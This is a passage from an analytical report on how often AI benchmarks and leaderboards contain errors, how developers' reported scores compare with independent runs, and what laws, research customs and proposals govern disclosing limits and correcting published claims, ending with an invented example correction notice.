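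Miller suspected that other researchers would find similar omissions in the rest of the August paper. Most of the published objections concerned a few of the ten results. The others may have had better citations, or fewer specialists may have read them closely.

Questions about OpenAI's own records have not been resolved as quickly. In September Thom asked the company whether his unpublished ChatGPT conversations had contributed to the non-sofic proof, and Sellke denied that they had, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI再爆惊天丑闻，窃走20年成果，顶级数学家怒了* (2026). Only OpenAI can check what data its model had received, though Thom can compare the published proof with his own work.

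## How common errors and late corrections are: studies of many benchmarks and releases

The disputes over FrontierMath, Llama 4 Maverick and the other cases became public because somebody found a fault. To learn how common such faults are, researchers have to choose benchmarks or announcements without regard to known faults and then check them. Several groups have done this for part of the problem. Some checked benchmark questions for errors, others checked published scores, and a group in Britain examined press releases about health research.

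### Finding faulty questions from the pattern of answers

Truong and colleagues searched nine widely used benchmarks for errors, in subjects including school mathematics, medicine and Thai school exams. As far as they knew, nobody had systematically revised seven of the nine before. For each benchmark, they began with a table of results from a public leaderboard, with a row for each of 40 to 91 models and a column for each question. Each cell held 1 if the grader marked the model's answer correct and 0 if not.

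If a model's average score is a fair summary of its ability, its chance of answering a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(*z* − *θ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. The chance rises with ability on every question. Models that get one question right should therefore do better than average on any other, so the correlation between any two columns should be positive.

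A wrong answer key can reverse this. Suppose four models score 80%, 70%, 40% and 30% on a test, and on one question only the two weakest match the stored answer. That question's results will correlate negatively with those of most other questions. Truong and colleagues calculated each question's average correlation with the rest, took the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark and gave most of them to people who knew the subject. For example, two licensed medical professionals read the medical questions, and a native speaker read the Thai ones.

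Some errors were obvious on inspection. An econometrics question referred to "an identical situation to that of question 21", but the benchmark did not include question 21. In a Thai question about counting nouns, the software that scanned the exam apparently misread the numeral seven as a three, so the correct answer was missing from the options.

In the benchmark where the method worked best, reviewers confirmed that 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) were faulty. This is not the benchmark's error rate, because the method picked those 50 for looking wrong. Forty-two faulty questions would be about 17% of the smallest benchmark in the study (252 questions) but only 0.7% of the largest (5,693). The 84% figure also doesn't measure how many faults the method missed.

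The method will certainly miss some wrong keys. If every model disagrees with a wrong key, the column contains only zeros and has no correlation with anything. This makes the method a poor fit for a new and very hard test such as Humanity's Last Exam, where every model is especially likely to disagree with a wrong key. A sound question can also look suspicious if it tests a different skill from the rest.

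Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a summary of this work from the researchers' own university, omits most of these limits. It gives 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks. It also says that the team examined "thousands of benchmarks" and that up to one in twenty is invalid. The paper examined nine, and its 5% refers to questions in one of them, GSM8K. The article seems to use "benchmark" to mean a single question.

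### Several error rates for one test

Even for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 5% is only one of several defensible figures.

| What counts as an error | Questions checked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier review's estimate, cited by Truong and colleagues | Whole test | about 5% |
| Ambiguous questions and wrong keys in that review's labels | 997 | 8.8% (88) |
| The same, plus 16 that the new review found | 997 | 10.4% (104) |
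| Ambiguous questions and wrong keys in a separate check | First 100 | about 2% |
| The same separate check, including grading faults | First 100 | about 30% |

In the separate check, OpenAI's o1 model reviewed the questions, and people then inspected its judgements. About 28 of the 30 faults were in the grading software. For example, one question asked for a total price in dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

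Those 28 faults come from one leaderboard's grader, so a developer who runs GSM8K with better software avoids them, but the wrong answer keys affect everyone who uses the benchmark. An error rate for GSM8K therefore depends on whether it describes the questions or one organisation's grading of them, and readers of a launch post seldom know which grader the developer used.

### Repairs to Terminal-Bench

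Terminal-Bench 2.0 had many faulty tasks despite careful preparation. Before its release, people and language models reviewed its 89 command-line tasks and tried to find ways of cheating on them. Within months, more than 50 user reports of faulty tasks were open. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the whole benchmark and found that 28 tasks (31%) needed repair.

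| Fault | Tasks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 | For example, the tests required an unchanged database file, but the instructions did not mention this |
| Changes after release | 12 | Software packages, websites or online services that the task relied on had changed |
| Unsuitable environment | 8 | For example, the task allowed too little memory or time for a correct solution to run reliably |

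Some tasks had more than one fault. In the audit, AI agents gathered the evidence and proposed repairs, and the benchmark's maintainers decided which to accept. The agents found 71.4% of the 28 faulty tasks on the final list, and 57.1% of the tasks they flagged were on it. These figures correspond to 35 flagged tasks, 20 of them on the list. Agents alone would have missed eight faulty tasks and changed 15 that the maintainers left as they were.

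A smaller check in the same paper comes closer to estimating how common faults are across benchmarks. Buchanan and colleagues drew 34 tasks at random from Harbor-Index, a collection based on 29 benchmarks. The agents flagged 14 of the tasks, and the collection's own team reviewed all 34 by hand. The team confirmed 12 of those flags, or 35% of the sample, and found further faults that the agents had missed. However, the collection was still a draft, and many of the tasks had been rewritten for it, which may have introduced new errors.

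### Stable rankings and changed scores

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents, each a model in a particular harness, on both the old and the repaired version of Terminal-Bench. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places.

That correlation allows more movement than it seems to. The measure they used, Spearman's *ρ*, is

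*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the number of places an agent moved and *n* is the number of agents. If there were no ties, a value of 0.958 for 19 agents means that the squared moves add up to 48. This would happen if four agents each fell three places and the three below each of them moved up by one. Sixteen of the 19 agents would then be in a new position. At the other extreme, at least six must have moved.

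The old version's ranking was therefore stable enough to separate strong agents from weak ones. But the old version could have misled readers who were choosing between closely ranked agents or asking whether agents can do most of this work.

The repairs helped some agents more than others. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that could rarely solve hard tasks, and the two weakest agents lost points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's harness climbed three places. Its new score was more than 7 points higher than the general relationship between old and new scores predicts, so nobody can reliably convert an old Terminal-Bench score into a new one without rerunning the agent.

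The 28 repairs raise the average score on the whole benchmark by about four points, and most of that change came from a few tasks. Pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to above 50%, usually because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. The average pass rate went up on 17 of the repaired tasks and down on ten, though many of the falls are small enough to be chance. The largest fall, from 53% to 37%, was on a task whose broken set-up had given credit for wrong output.

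Other repairs have raised scores a lot, including Zhai and colleagues' repair of Humanity's Last Exam. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) repaired a test in which agents move data between systems and reshape it into tables. One agent's success rate on the reshaping stage rose from 22.7% to 32.5% (46 to 66 of 203 sets of tables), with no change to the agent.

Their error figures need the same care as OpenAI's 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. They found a benchmark error in 82.7% of the tasks they audited, but they audited only the 81 tasks that the agent attempted and failed, and a single faulty column was enough to count a task as having an error. The benchmark caused 33% of the 660 column mismatches, and the agent caused the rest. Replacing the agent's older model with a newer one had already raised its successes from 2 to 46, so the old low scores were due mostly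 to the model and only partly to the test.

Corrections change rankings more when models are nearly equal or when a fault affects one type of system. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original GSM8K and second from the top after the earlier review's corrections. When strong models answer almost every sound question correctly, the faulty questions can determine their order.

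The ungraded episodes Liu found in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are an example of the other kind, because they penalised one general-purpose harness whatever model it ran. Liu compared 27 archived runs from this harness and a specialised one, and found that grading every episode reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs, or about one in seven.

### Corrections that do not reach the published table

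Repairing a program corrects only the scores from later runs. Scores already on a leaderboard stay wrong until someone recalculates and replaces them. Liu found this problem in the leaderboard's prices as well as its scores.

The leaderboard lists what each run cost. Its software often recorded one request to a model twice, in an outer and an inner layer of the program, and then added both. Of 94 published rows that Liu could match to a log, 44 had a doubled cost. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 is listed at $149.98 but cost $74.99. Both prices are believable for 50 tasks, so a reader has no reason to doubt the larger one. Because only some rows are doubled, the error also changes which systems look like good value.

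The maintainers confirmed the problem and added notes to the website in October 2026 saying that costs were overstated by differing amounts. A month later, they had not recalculated the costs. They had stopped developing the leaderboard's software in July, and the results were in a fixed archive. People who had already downloaded the data or copied a price into a paper would not see the notes. Meta's launch post, which still shows the original LMArena rating, is a simpler example of a published figure that readers may see without its caveat.

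Recalculating old results can create new errors. Liu also studied *τ*²-bench, a customer-service test whose maintainers offer a command for regrading saved conversations with newer software. In one set of banking tasks, an announced improvement to the grader moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The maintainers had warned that scores were not comparable across versions and published tables of the results before and after the change.

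On a set of telecom tasks, the command misidentified the type of four files and rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual steps but reported the final score as usual.

Liu's own report needed a correction too. In the first version, dated 3 September 2026, Liu overlooked 73 episodes that the grader had scored, because the grader's record of them was in the middle of the file and not at the end. Liu posted the correction on 2 November, 60 days later.

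Liu audited two leaderboards and did not choose them at random. Liu argues that such errors are common elsewhere because many leaderboards combine programs written by different people, and a fault in the connection between them can produce a plausible but wrong number. This is a good reason to check other leaderboards, but it gives no estimate of how many are wrong.

### Developers' scores and independent runs

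Errors in benchmarks and leaderboards do not show that developers misreport their results. Epoch AI checked for misreporting on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in chemistry, physics and biology. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared the developer's reported score with Epoch AI's own.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
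| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Maverick's reported score is close to Epoch AI's, even though its LMArena rating came from a different version. A gap like the 15 points between the two FrontierMath results for o3 would have stood out.

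This test could still miss a small bias, because with these standard errors a single score would have to be four to six points too high before the difference became significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. The other seven scores came from the developers. Six of them are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points in the developers' favour. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six would be higher about 6% of the time. This could be luck, or developers could have a slight tendency to publish the more favourable of several runs.

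The comparison also cannot detect errors in the answer key, because both organisations mark against the same key and can get matching scores even when it is wrong.

GPQA Diamond is also one of the easiest benchmarks on which to catch an inflated score, because outsiders can run it and it is the second most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements that Baack and colleagues collected. Most of the others are far more obscure. Of the 231 benchmarks in those announcements, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

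For those 146 benchmarks, the announcements give readers no rival's score to compare with the developer's. Competitors also have less reason to run the tests and find their faults. Baack and colleagues left out system cards, which may contain more comparisons. Still, Epoch AI's reassuring result comes from better-checked benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about a benchmark that one company used once.

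Developers may also describe the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one, while some others listed it under reasoning. Developers can therefore use a correct score to support a claim that the benchmark was not designed to test.

### Press releases about health research

No comparable study has measured how often AI announcements leave out a caveat that their writers already know, but an older study examined a similar problem in health research. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, for example by turning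 "is associated with" into "causes".

| Exaggeration | Press releases | News after an exaggerated release | News after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusion about humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press release, which the scientists had usually approved. The study can't prove that the releases caused the news stories to exaggerate, since some papers may be easy for anyone writing about them to overstate.

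Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, and confirmed two of the three links. They again found a large difference for causal claims (82% against 16%) and for conclusions about humans (72% against 9%), but not for advice. They suspected that this was partly because of their definition, which would count a harmless reminder not to eat too much chocolate as an exaggeration if the paper did not include it.

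The results on caveats are more relevant to AI announcements. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) added 534 releases from scientific journals to the earlier set. Only about one release in seven had a caveat about its advice or its causal claim. When a release included a caveat about its causal claim, 46% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when the release had none. Releases with caveats did not get less coverage.

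Reporters probably also depend on what an AI company puts in its launch post, especially on the first day, when few outsiders have tested the model. If so, a sentence about the harness beside the score would reach many more readers than a footnote. But the rates of 33% to 40% should not be applied to AI companies. Rates differ even within health research, where journals exaggerated causal claims in 21% of their releases and universities in 33%. AI companies also sell what they announce, and many of their announcements have no peer-reviewed paper to compare them with.

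The incentive to exaggerate may also differ. The British studies found no clear evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, but a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that they were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

The parallel also covers only limits that the writer could have mentioned at the time. It applies to OpenAI's choice of harness for GPT-6 Astra, but not to the wrong answers in FrontierMath that Epoch AI had not yet discovered.

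### Which findings concern delay

Most of this evidence measures how common errors are. Truong et al. and Buchanan et al. counted faulty questions and tasks, Epoch AI looked for misreported scores, and the health studies counted exaggerations and missing caveats. None of these counts shows how long a fault stayed unnoticed. A benchmark with errors in 30% of its tasks could get its first warning the day after its announcement or two years later.

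Liu's audit has the clearest dates, but they start when Liu reported the errors, not when the wrong scores were published. They therefore cover only the last part of the delay, the time maintainers took to respond to a specific complaint. The maintainers of the agent leaderboard responded within about a month, but Liu's reports to the maintainers of *τ*²-bench and of the original customer-service test still had no reply on 3 November.

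Outsiders had publicly identified about half of the 28 faulty tasks before the Terminal-Bench audit, so the first caveats about those tasks predate it, and the repairs came later. The 12 tasks that broke after release did so because a package or website changed. The delay for those tasks should be counted from that change, since nobody could have found the faults before it. Rerunning the reference solution regularly would catch such changes soon after they happen.

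Truong and colleagues recommend applying their method to the answers of 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which a new benchmark will not have for some time. Using a language model to review the questions avoids this wait. Corrections also depend on benchmark makers' willingness to make them. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that benchmark makers' reactions had been "mixed" and that many were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

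Baack and colleagues concluded that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. In their main example, Humanity's Last Exam, over 60% of the 2025 mentions came after FutureHouse's report. But 47% of the days between the exam's release and the end of the year also came after that report, and new benchmarks usually take some months to catch on. The figure shows that developers kept using the exam, but not whether they would have used it more without the criticism.

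## Rules and customs for disclosing limits and correcting claims

The main laws on AI developers' claims in California, the European Union and at the US federal level set no fixed deadline for companies to correct a benchmark score. US advertising law forbids misleading scores, while newer AI laws deal mostly with safety information. Researchers have long-standing customs for correcting papers, but these don't extend to launch pages or social-media posts. Several groups have proposed ways to fill this gap, but their proposals are voluntary.

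### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the developer of a very large AI model to publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model. The basic report covers details such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. The largest developers must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks and what they found. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers can put all of this in a system card.

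SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. That rule could cover a score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, but it normally would not cover one in mathematics or programming. So even if the law had been in force, it would not have covered o3's 25% on FrontierMath or Maverick's rating of 1417.

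The California law sets no deadline for correcting a wrong number in a transparency report, though it sets deadlines for other disclosures. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and a large developer must publish a material change to its safety framework within 30 days.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting that duty. Companies that sign it can use it to show compliance, while others have to do so some other way. Signatories keep each model's documentation up to date and store old versions for ten years.

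For the most powerful models, the documentation must include evaluation results and describe how the company looked for limitations. It could contain much of the information missing from launch posts, but the public does not normally see it. Regulators can ask for it, businesses that build on the model receive part of it, and the code encourages but does not require companies to publish it. The code's safety chapter requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce severe risks. The chapter sets deadlines of between two and 15 days for reporting serious incidents, but no deadline for correcting a public score.

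US advertising law is older and broader. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices, including claims or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to a purchase. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. A company that says tests prove its claim needs to have tests that prove it.

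| Law | Whom it binds | When the duty begins | What can follow a breach | Ordinary benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | On release of the model | Up to $1 million per violation, for the large developers only | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | Before the model goes on the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In documents for regulators |
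| FTC Act, section 5 | Most companies that advertise in the US | On publication of the claim | Usually an order to stop, then fines for breaking the order | Covered if they matter to buyers |
| Lanham Act | Companies that advertise in the US | On publication of the claim | A competitor can sue for damages or a court order | Covered if false or misleading |

Advertising law applies to posts on X as well as launch pages, but it does not cover vague praise such as "the best model in the world", because US courts hold that no reasonable buyer relies on it. OpenAI's comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for its predecessor is more specific. Whether the footnote about the harness was enough would depend on how buyers understood the comparison. The FTC advises advertisers to put a qualification close to the claim, where people will notice it.

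The FTC applied the rule to a test score in its 2025 case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general text found 53% accuracy, because the developers had trained the underlying model mainly on academic writing. In the settlement, Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. It also agreed to email customers about the settlement, which reaches the original audience more directly than most benchmark corrections do.

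A company that quotes a score on a respected benchmark probably has a reasonable basis for it on launch day, even if an audit later finds that the answer key is wrong for a third of the tasks. Leaving the score up is harder to defend once the company knows, but the law does not specify how soon it must act. Competitors could sue sooner under the Lanham Act, although those with similar tables on their own launch pages may be reluctant to.

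### How researchers correct papers

Most AI papers first appear on arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post work before or without peer review. An author can replace a paper at any time, or withdraw it by adding a new version that gives the reason. In both cases, arXiv keeps the earlier versions public with their dates, which is how outsiders could date Epoch AI's footnote about OpenAI to the fifth version of the FrontierMath paper. arXiv sets no deadline for corrections and does not penalise an author who never posts one.

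Journals have more power, because an editor can correct or retract an article even if its authors object. Many follow the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, an association of editors and publishers. Under these guidelines, a journal corrects an article when a small part is wrong and retracts it when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable. The notice gives the reason and links to the article. The guidelines call for prompt notices but set no deadline, and the mean time from publication to retraction is about 918 days.

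Conferences check benchmarks mainly when they are submitted. In 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required anyone submitting a paper on a new dataset or benchmark to include the data, the code and a machine-readable description of the data. It could reject a submission without review if any of these were missing. The rule applies to the benchmark's makers at the submission deadline. It does not require them to fix faults found later, or require a company that quotes the benchmark to mention those faults.

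Mathematicians have addressed company announcements most directly. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), written by a working group of 16 researchers, warns that companies often announce results in press releases or blog posts without a research paper. Its signatories object that companies are seeking publicity "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate the work. They accept press releases that supplement peer review but not ones that replace it.

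The declaration's rule on sources is relevant to the dispute over OpenAI's sphere-packing proof. It makes human authors responsible for complete and accurate citations even when an AI system produced the argument. Because such systems are known to be poor at crediting ideas, authors should make an extra effort to find the sources and say openly when they can't. OpenAI published its ten results 60 days after the declaration without citing Miller's 2016 paper.

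Nobody can enforce these recommendations against a company. The working group acknowledged that mathematicians have "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that now affects their field. It asked collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet the standards expected of colleagues, but set no deadline for corrections and no penalty. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the text the day it was published, and the journal Nature did so on 18 June, according to the Leiden Declaration's news page.

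Later statements did not add a way to enforce corrections. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, criticised a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians. Their statement concerned human understanding and the pace of the race to solve famous problems, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. An October meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry addressed responsibility more specifically. Its report, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), recommends that when a paper doesn't specify who did what, all its authors should understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims. It adds that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces that responsibility, so by this standard a Lean certificate would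 not excuse a missing citation.

All these customs depend on a paper, which may come late. Google DeepMind announced its mathematics system AlphaProof in 2024 but published the system's methods in a journal more than a year later (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden working group, complained that technology companies often withhold key details of how an AI system reached its conclusions, as quoted in Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics*.

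No referee reviews a company's post on X, and no editor can retract it. When Kevin Weil deleted his post about ten Erdős problems, he removed both the claim and the place where a correction could have appeared. Had the claim been in an arXiv paper, withdrawing the paper would have left both the claim and the reason for withdrawing it visible. A company that also publishes a paper can correct the paper without changing the post.

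X's Community Notes are a partial remedy. Volunteers propose a note under a misleading post, and X displays it if contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. This puts the caveat where people read the claim, though the company that made the claim doesn't have to respond. A note also depends on volunteers noticing the problem and agreeing about it, which is more likely for a plain falsehood than for an undisclosed harness setting.

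### What AI companies do by custom

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a major release, but Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing its card. The launch date in the table comes from *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), a review of the model by the software company Promptfoo.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days from launch |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google launches the model with benchmark scores but no model card | 0 |
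| 2 April | Google describes the card as "forthcoming" | 8 |
| 16 April | First version of the card | 22 |
| 9 May | Updated card, with an explanation of the SWE-bench Verified score | 45 |
| 27 June | A further update of the card | 94 |
| By 29 August | British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of a breach of trust | 157 |

At launch, Google claimed that Gemini 2.5 led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google mentioned only a "custom agent setup" for the SWE-bench Verified score, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Earlier comparisons of harnesses showed that the undisclosed details of such a setup could change a score by many points.

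The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out 22 days after the launch. The 9 May version, if not an earlier one, explained that for SWE-bench the model made several attempts at each task and then scored them itself. This is an exception to the card's general note, which describes Gemini's scores as single-attempt results "unless indicated otherwise". The exception appears in the paragraph after that note.

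In the earlier pass@3 example, at least one of three attempts was right on 87.5% of tasks. If the model picks a correct attempt in four out of five of those cases, it will score 70%, compared with 50% for a single attempt. Google did not publish how much its method added to the reported 63.8%. According to the card, rivals' SWE-bench scores came from their own reports and were produced with different harnesses.

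Google attributed the delay to its policy of publishing technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). It also told Fortune that it had tested the model before release. The publication policy may explain why a full safety report was not ready, but it doesn't explain the missing sentence about SWE-bench. Google had to choose the set-up before it could obtain the score, so it knew the relevant details on launch day.

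Critics were more concerned about safety information. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the release with three voluntary pledges. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major new models and to cover in them "significant limitations in performance" that affect how people should use the models. It made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The pledges bind only the companies that made them and carry no penalty for breaking them. As Nolan and Kahn describe them, they also set no deadline for publishing a report after a release.

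When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). Months later, after the British lawmakers' complaint, Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025).

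Google's competitors followed the custom more closely, though not always. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* contrasts Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had released system cards with their models. But Nolan and Kahn point out that OpenAI released the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool itself.

Under SB 53, a Californian developer of a large enough model could no longer wait 22 days to publish the required information. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but a company would struggle to claim that exemption for a preview sold to subscribers. The developer would still not have to explain a programming score in the report.

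Google's May update lists the March and May versions of the model side by side and explains in a footnote that the earlier one has a new name. Other companies could copy this format. Readers can see that the newer version scored higher on two programming tests, LiveCodeBench and Aider Polyglot, and slightly lower on the nine other benchmarks that Google ran on both. If Google had overwritten the old column, anyone without a saved copy would have missed most of those declines.

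Google DeepMind's online list, *Model cards*, is less useful for reconstructing dates because it gives many cards only the date of their latest update. The cards for the first two generations of Gemma models have the same date in February 2025, although Google released those models in 2024. Anyone who treated such a date as the publication date would miscalculate the delay.

Change logs are also inconsistent. OpenAI kept one for GPT-6 Astra's system card but not for the launch page, where it had changed the scores. Conflict-of-interest statements depend on what a benchmark's makers choose to disclose or, as with FrontierMath, on what a sponsor's contract allows.

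Leaderboards have more leverage because they control their own rankings. Arena, for example, can now remove a model that differs from the one it tested, but it cannot make Meta correct its launch post.

### Proposals for better reports

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard report for each model that would list every benchmark with its metric and prompting method. Developers would link to the report wherever people get the model. The report would also come with a way to challenge its claims, including a form, a named team and published response timelines. If the developer confirmed a fault, it would have to correct the report or test the model again.

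Dhar and colleagues' proposal would set a deadline for answering a complaint, counted from the day someone submits it. Gabor's objection to SWE-Bench Pro, posted the day after OpenAI recommended the test, would have had such a deadline. However, the proposal lets each developer choose the number of days and includes no penalty for missing the deadline.

A form also can't supply information that a developer never published. When Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for the Chinese model Qwen3-4B-Base, they had to leave the metric blank for six of its 11 capability benchmarks, and they had no safety results to enter.

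Evaluation Cards, a system built by Reuel and colleagues, gathers published results and traces each score to the exact test behind it, without asking developers to fill in forms. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH to the model's accuracy on one part of a version called MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis. The system also flags missing settings and disagreements between sources. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

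Automatic flags could draw attention to a doubtful score before anyone writes a complaint. They help less with faults that nobody has documented, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled. A flag also does not oblige the developer to do anything.

The two proposals differ mainly over who does the work, although Dhar is an author of both. Reuel and colleagues argue that separate forms repeat work already done for system cards and that evaluators have seldom adopted such forms. Dhar and colleagues try to limit the effort by offering templates and software that drafts some fields, and by not requiring tests that need excessive computing. Automatic collection is more likely to cover many models soon. But only the developer can supply an unpublished setting or correct its own announcement, so some version of the EvalCards complaint route would still be necessary.

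### Numbered versions and notes on changes

Buchanan and colleagues want benchmark makers to treat tests like software, giving each release a number, a public record of changes and a digest for every task. A digest is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Two evaluators could compare digests to confirm that they had run the same tasks. Epoch AI's changelog for version 2 of FrontierMath already provides part of this record.

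Terminal-Bench shows why a benchmark score should be reported with the version, the harness and the time limit. Version 2.0 has an official repair, version 2.1, and a separate "Verified" edition from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai's repairs to the tasks' environments alone shifted Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.5 points. Two harnesses running GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points apart, and giving agents up to 32 times as long closed most of that gap.

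Rerunning older models on each new version of a benchmark can be expensive. Buchanan and colleagues tested the longer time limits on only some of their agents because of the cost. Regrading the models' saved answers is much cheaper, but it works only if the answer key or the grader changed. If the wording of a question changed, the model has to answer it again.

The simplest proposal for launch pages came from Vincent Sunn Chen, who told Forlini that companies should report what changed whenever they revise a score. The obvious objection is that companies are under pressure during a launch. At OpenAI, different research teams calculate different scores and send them to a central team.

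That pressure could excuse a rushed footnote, but it is a weak reason for leaving out a change log, since adding a line or two after publication delays nothing. Companies may worry more about their reputation, because one that records every revision can look less careful than a rival that changes its numbers silently. A shared rule would remove that disadvantage, so leaderboards or an industry group have a good reason to adopt one.

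A detailed correction can also leak a test. According to its model card, Google keeps the prompts for some safety tests from the team that develops the model, so that nobody tunes the model to them. Publishing a faulty question in full would defeat that purpose. A benchmark's makers can instead publish the number of faulty items, the type of fault and the effect on scores. A digest of a very short file can also reveal its contents. If the file contains only a whole number below a million, anyone can compute the digest of every possibility and find the answer. Adding a long, secret string of random characters to the file prevents this.

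### A model correction notice

Suppose an invented company announces on its website and on X that its model, Tern 2, leads a rival called Heron 4 on an 800-question chemistry test. An outside chemist then finds wrong stored answers. The company's notice could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim, 2 March 2026 | Tern 2 scores 74.0% on FieldChem 1.0 (592 of 800) and leads Heron 4, which scores 73.0% (584 of 800) |
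| Corrected score | Tern 2 scores 77.3% on FieldChem 1.1 (611 of 790) |
| Reason | The stored answers to 40 questions were wrong. The benchmark's makers corrected 30 and removed the other 10 questions |
| Method | The company regraded the saved answers. The model, the harness and the number of attempts (one) are unchanged |
| Effect on comparisons | Heron 4, regraded in the same way, scores 77.5% (612 of 790). The company withdraws its claim that Tern 2 leads |
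| Scores not corrected | Kestrel 3's score comes from its developer's report on version 1.0 and is not comparable with the new scores |
| Dates | Outside report on 16 March (day 14), acknowledgement on 20 March (day 18), corrected score on 30 March (day 28) |

The effect on comparisons is the most important entry, because the new score alone would look like good news. Tern 2 gained 3.3 points, but Heron 4 gained 4.5. The gap is now one question, so the models are effectively tied. The original gap of eight questions was also too small to say confidently which model was better.

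The company should put the notice's link directly beside the score on its launch page and leave the old figure visible but crossed out. On X, it should reply to its original post and also share that post again with the correction, because many people who saw the claim will never open the replies:

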